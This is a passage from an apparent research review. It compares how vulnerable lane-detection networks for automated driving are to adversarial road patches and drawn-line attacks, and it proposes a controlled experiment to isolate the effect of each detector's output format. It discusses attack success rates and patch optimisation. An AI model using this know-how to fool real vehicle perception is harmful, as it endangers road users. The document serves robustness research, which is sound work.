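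Backbone depth can't explain the gap between LaneATT and UltraFast. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors with deeper backbones tended to cope better with shadows and other natural disturbances, but LaneATT, with a 34-layer backbone, strayed further under the patch in 2022 than UltraFast, with an 18-layer one (0.72 m against 0.58 m). Depth is also little help in explaining the other two detectors' results, because their backbones belong to different families. SCNN's is probably VGG-16, the only backbone its official code supports.

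Image size cannot explain the largest gap, because PolyLaneNet and LaneATT both shrink the picture to 640 by 360 pixels.

Training is harder to rule out as an explanation for the differences. While developing PolyLaneNet, Tabelini and colleagues changed one factor at a time and measured accuracy on the TuSimple validation images.

| Version of PolyLaneNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard (EfficientNet-b0, cubic curves) | 88.62% |
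| Straight lines instead of cubics | 88.63% |
| ResNet-34 backbone | 88.07% |
| ResNet-50 backbone | 83.37% |
| No pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs | 84.37% |
| No rotated, mirrored or cropped training images | 78.63% |

Replacing cubics with straight lines barely changed accuracy on clean images, while a change in the training images lowered it by 10 points. Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to behaviour under attack, but choices that affect it this much probably affect robustness too.

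### The change of camera and dataset

All four networks were trained on TuSimple images and then used to steer through comma2k19 drives, which were filmed with a different camera. A network that adapted badly to the new images might have been easier to attack for that reason alone. Sato and Chen offer this as one of two explanations for LaneATT's poor results. The other is its use of preset straight lines.

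Their later retraining experiment tests the first explanation fairly directly. LaneATT drove better on clean roads after retraining, so it had evidently adapted to the new images, but its deviation under attack fell by only 1 cm. If a poor fit to those images had been the main cause of its weakness, the deviation should have fallen much further. However, the retraining started from the TuSimple weights, so LaneATT may have kept some of what it had learned from the older images.

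For the group as a whole, the dataset mattered more. The gap between the best and worst detectors under attack shrank from 34 cm to 19 cm with the same formats and backbones, so a good part of the original spread came from the weights. UltraFast and LaneATT stayed in third and fourth place, which is better evidence for an effect of the format, but the backbone could explain it equally well.

Sato and Chen took the retraining labels from openpilot, so all four networks learned to imitate the same model. This may have made their behaviour more alike, which would partly explain the smaller gap.

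### Straight lines on straight roads

Sato and Chen concede that PolyLaneNet's bias towards straight lines probably helped it, because highways are generally straight. In the extreme case, a detector that ignored the camera and always reported two straight lines directly ahead would look perfectly robust, because no patch could affect it. It would look robust even on bends, because the test compares the car's course under attack with its course without the attack.

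Only the benign failure rate would expose this detector. If a car keeps going straight where the road curves with radius R, it is off course by about s²/2R after s metres. For a radius of 600 m, the error reaches 0.735 m after about 30 m, or 1.5 seconds at 45 mph. On a straight road, the car could pass both tests.

PolyLaneNet is clearly not like this, since the white-box patch diverted it in 31 of 40 scenarios, but it shows some of the same tendency. Tabelini and colleagues also measured lane position deviation, an error score for the two ego-lane lines that is more sensitive to curvature than TuSimple accuracy. The best possible straight lines had an error of 1.512 on the test images and the best possible cubics 0.732, so curves could in principle halve the error. The trained network's error fell only from 2.532 with straight lines to 2.314 with cubics, or 9%. The two comparisons use different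 images, so they are only roughly comparable, but PolyLaneNet seems to have made little use of its ability to output curves.

One reason to doubt that the bias towards straight lines explains everything is that other detectors share it. LaneATT starts from straight lines, and the training method that Qin and colleagues describe for UltraFast penalises changes of slope. If the released version of UltraFast was trained that way, the two detectors that did worst under the white-box patch in 2022 had some of the same preference that supposedly protected PolyLaneNet.

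The other reason is that PolyLaneNet performs poorly when the car is not pointing along the road. Tabelini and colleagues retrained it on ELAS, a set of images from Brazilian cities, and found that its accuracy dropped significantly during lane changes. They suspect that it was trained on too few examples of them. A successful attack turns the car in the same way, so PolyLaneNet's bias may protect it at first but stop helping, or even do harm, once the car starts to veer.

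If straight roads are the main cause, PolyLaneNet's lead should shrink on bends, and the direction of the attack should matter. On a left-hand bend, a network biased towards straight lines already errs towards the outside, so it should be easier to push right than left. Sato and Chen do not report results for bends separately.

### Explanations for LaneATT, UltraFast and SCNN

Sato and Chen's other explanation for LaneATT's vulnerability is that a drawn line resembles its preset straight lines. This could explain the drawn-line attack's 90% success rate, but LaneATT also deviated the most under the white-box patch in 2022, and a patch need not contain anything like a line. Black-box patches made on any of the four detectors diverted it in at least 88% of scenarios. LaneATT seems to have been vulnerable in general, which needs a broader explanation than resemblance to straight lines.

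LaneATT is also the only line-anchor detector in the comparison. Sato and Chen write that no other had public code at the time, and they leave open whether the weakness is specific to LaneATT or shared by all line-anchor detectors. In the later study of sunlight stripes, the line-anchor detector CLRerNet was fooled more often than one pixel-labelling network and less often than the other, which does not suggest that line-anchor detectors are especially vulnerable.

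Researchers could test the explanation by recording which preset line LaneATT selects before and during an attack. If the attack works because the drawn line matches a preset line, LaneATT should switch to that preset. If LaneATT keeps the original preset and shifts its offsets, the straight presets are probably not the cause.

Sato and Chen give contradictory explanations for the difference between SCNN and UltraFast. The drawn line succeeded in 58% of scenarios against SCNN and 83% against UltraFast, although both detectors assign probabilities to positions in the image. In the workshop paper, they suggest that UltraFast relies too much on local features because it decides row by row, while SCNN may use more global cues, such as lane lines being roughly parallel. In their conference paper of the same year, they conclude that SCNN is "less dependent on global information" than the other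 detectors.

The evidence for the second claim is indirect. On clean roads, SCNN's deviation estimated from single frames correlated at 0.93 with its deviation over the whole drive, compared with 0.38 to 0.54 for the others. Sato and Chen infer that SCNN detects the same spot consistently from frame to frame. But the correlation doesn't show which part of the image SCNN used. A network that relied on the whole scene could be just as consistent, because most of the scene also changes little in a twentieth of a second.

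UltraFast may well depend on local texture, but nobody has shown that it does so more than SCNN. Its output layer receives features from the whole image, but the network could still rely on a small part of it. Qin and colleagues also encouraged attention to local detail by adding a pixel-labelling task that is used only during training.

Researchers could get a better answer by replacing one small area of the image at a time with plain grey and measuring how far the part of the detected line near the car moves. If a network uses local features, its output should change mainly when the grey area covers the line itself.

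### Four networks with the same output format

A study at Graz University of Technology approaches the question from the other side. Blazevic and colleagues kept the output format fixed and varied the network. All four of their detectors label pixels, and all four came with weights trained on CULane:

- a plain ResNet-50 with a pixel-labelling output;
- SCNN and RESA, which use the same ResNet-50 backbone but also pass information across the feature map;
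- ERFNet, a separate and more compact segmentation network.

The cars drove at a target speed of 100 km/h in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads. In one test, the patch stayed in the same place in the camera image. In the other, more realistic test, it lay on the simulated road 60 m along the route, so its appearance changed as the car approached.

| Network | Success, patch fixed in the image | Success, patch on the road | Effect of successful attacks on the road |
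|---|---|---|---|
| ERFNet | 99% | 21% | Car steered off the road |
| SCNN | 100% | 48% | Car stopped |
| RESA | 100% | 67% | Car steered off the road |
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 98% | Car stopped |

With the patch on the road, success rates ranged from 21% to 98% among networks with the same output format, a gap of 77 points. In Sato and Chen's 2021 tests, the widest gap between formats was 60 points, for the drawn line. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, so these gaps are not directly comparable. But such a wide gap within one format makes it risky to treat SCNN as representative of all segmentation detectors. The backbone doesn't fully explain the differences either, because three of the networks share one and their success rates still range from 48% to 98%.

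Four features of the experiment make the ranking less reliable than it looks. One is that Blazevic and colleagues optimised the patch for a single frame of an unattacked drive. When the patch stayed fixed in the image, it succeeded almost every time against all four networks. The differences appeared only when the viewpoint changed, so ERFNet's 21% may mean that the patches used against it worked only from a narrow range of positions. Blazevic and colleagues similarly suspect that ERFNet depends more on where the patch appears in the image. A patch optimised over many frames, like the dirty road patch, might remove much of ERFNet's advantage.

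SCNN may also have looked more robust to the patch on the road because the attack on it ran for 250 iterations, while the attacks on the other detectors ran for 500. However, 250 iterations were enough for complete success against SCNN when the patch stayed fixed in the image.

A third problem is that the networks were not all tested in the same scenarios. Blazevic and colleagues started with 100 scenarios but kept only those that a network completed without an attack. The reported rates are consistent with only a few run counts: 60 for ResNet-50 (98.33%), 40 or 80 for SCNN (47.50%), and 29, 58 or 87 for ERFNet (20.69%). If ERFNet completed only 29 scenarios, it may have shared few of them with ResNet-50. The gap between 21% and 98% is too large to be due to small samples, but differences in road difficulty could have contributed to it.

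The definition of success matters most. An attack counted if the car left the road, or if the software found fewer than two lane lines in more than half of the last 20 steps. The car brakes when it detects no lines, and every successful attack on ResNet-50 and SCNN ended with the car stopped. If only leaving the road had counted, both networks would have scored 0%, and ResNet-50 would have ranked joint first for robustness instead of last. Stopping on a motorway is also dangerous, but Sato and Chen measured a different failure, since their simulated car always kept its recorded speed.

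The group's follow-up study, *Securing the Lane*, used the same four networks and simulator but changed the training instead. It reports that adversarial training and Gaussian noise significantly reduced attack success without lowering accuracy, whereas blurring did little. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its output format, so these results, like those for the retrained PolyLaneNet, suggest that a detector's robustness is not fixed by its type.

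### The ranking under natural road illusions

If the output format were the main cause, detectors of the same type should rank similarly in other tests. The 2026 benchmark of shadows, reflections, road damage and traffic partly tests this. Zhang and colleagues trained every detector on the same simulated images. In the table below, a rank of 1 means the most robust of the four types. The curve regressor is PolyLaneNet in the patch test and BézierLaneNet in the benchmark. The last column gives the loss in F1 as a fraction of the detector's F1 on undisturbed images.

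| Type | Patch test, 2022 | Benchmark, accuracy points lost | Benchmark, F1 points lost | Benchmark, share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve regressor | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Segmentation (SCNN) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Row-anchor (UltraFast) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Line-anchor (LaneATT) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

None of the three benchmark rankings matches the patch test, and they don't match each other. By accuracy, SCNN, UltraFast and LaneATT keep their patch-test order, but the curve regressor falls from first to last. By share of F1 lost, the curve regressor is first again and LaneATT moves up to second.

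Two newer line-anchor detectors in the benchmark, CLRNet and LaneFormer, lost 11% and 12% of their F1, compared with 20% for LaneATT. Losses for the four types in the table range from 18% to 26%, so detectors of one type differed about as much as the types did. The output format could still matter more for optimised patches than for shadows, but the benchmark does not support a general ranking by type.

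### An experiment to isolate the output format

To isolate the effect of the output format, researchers would have to test several formats with the same backbone, which is feasible. Liao and colleagues used ResNet-34 for every lane detector in their study of planted triggers, and PolyLaneNet loses only about half a point of accuracy with that backbone. SCNN can also run on a backbone other than VGG-16, as the Graz study did with ResNet-50.

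All the networks should learn from the same images, with the same pretraining and the same rotated and cropped copies. The images should include many bends, so that no network can do well by always expecting straight lines. Before any attack, the networks should keep the car about equally well centred on straight and curved roads.

One network per format would not be enough. Retraining moved PolyLaneNet's deviation under attack by 16 cm, which is more than the gap between any two neighbours in the original ranking (10 to 14 cm). Each format therefore needs several training runs from different random starting points, and preferably a second backbone. The deviation y can then be split into parts:

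y<sub>fbr</sub> = μ + F<sub>f</sub> + B<sub>b</sub> + (FB)<sub>fb</sub> + ε<sub>fbr</sub>

Here μ is the overall average, F<sub>f</sub> is the effect of format f, and B<sub>b</sub> is the effect of backbone b. The term (FB)<sub>fb</sub> covers any effect specific to one combination of format and backbone, as when a format is robust with only one of the backbones. The last term, ε<sub>fbr</sub>, is the variation between training runs r. Format matters if the differences in F are clearly larger than this variation and hold for both backbones.

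Training each combination of four formats and two backbones three times would produce 24 networks. PolyLaneNet took about 35 hours to train on a single graphics card in 2020. If the others took as long, training all 24 would take 840 hours, or five weeks, on one such card. If deviations vary by about 0.3 m between clips, an 80% chance of detecting a 10 cm difference between two networks requires roughly 140 test clips for each, or fewer if both are tested on the same clips. More clips cannot replace the repeated training runs, because they only make the measurements of each set of weights more precise.

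The attacks should be tuned to each network until further searching no longer helps. Half the clips should be on bends, with attacks that push the car towards both the inside and the outside. The results should list cars that leave the lane separately from cars whose detector finds no lines, since the Graz ranking depends heavily on how the two are counted.

One part of the experiment needs no new training. Researchers could fit a cubic to UltraFast's points before passing them to the controller, as openpilot's software does with its own points. This would change the rigidity of the final line but not the backbone or weights. The attacker would have to recompute the patch with the fit included, which is possible because gradients can pass through a least-squares fit. If the car then strayed much less than with the unfitted points, rigidity would partly explain PolyLaneNet's results. If it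 strayed just as far, PolyLaneNet's weights, its backbone or the straight roads would be more likely explanations.
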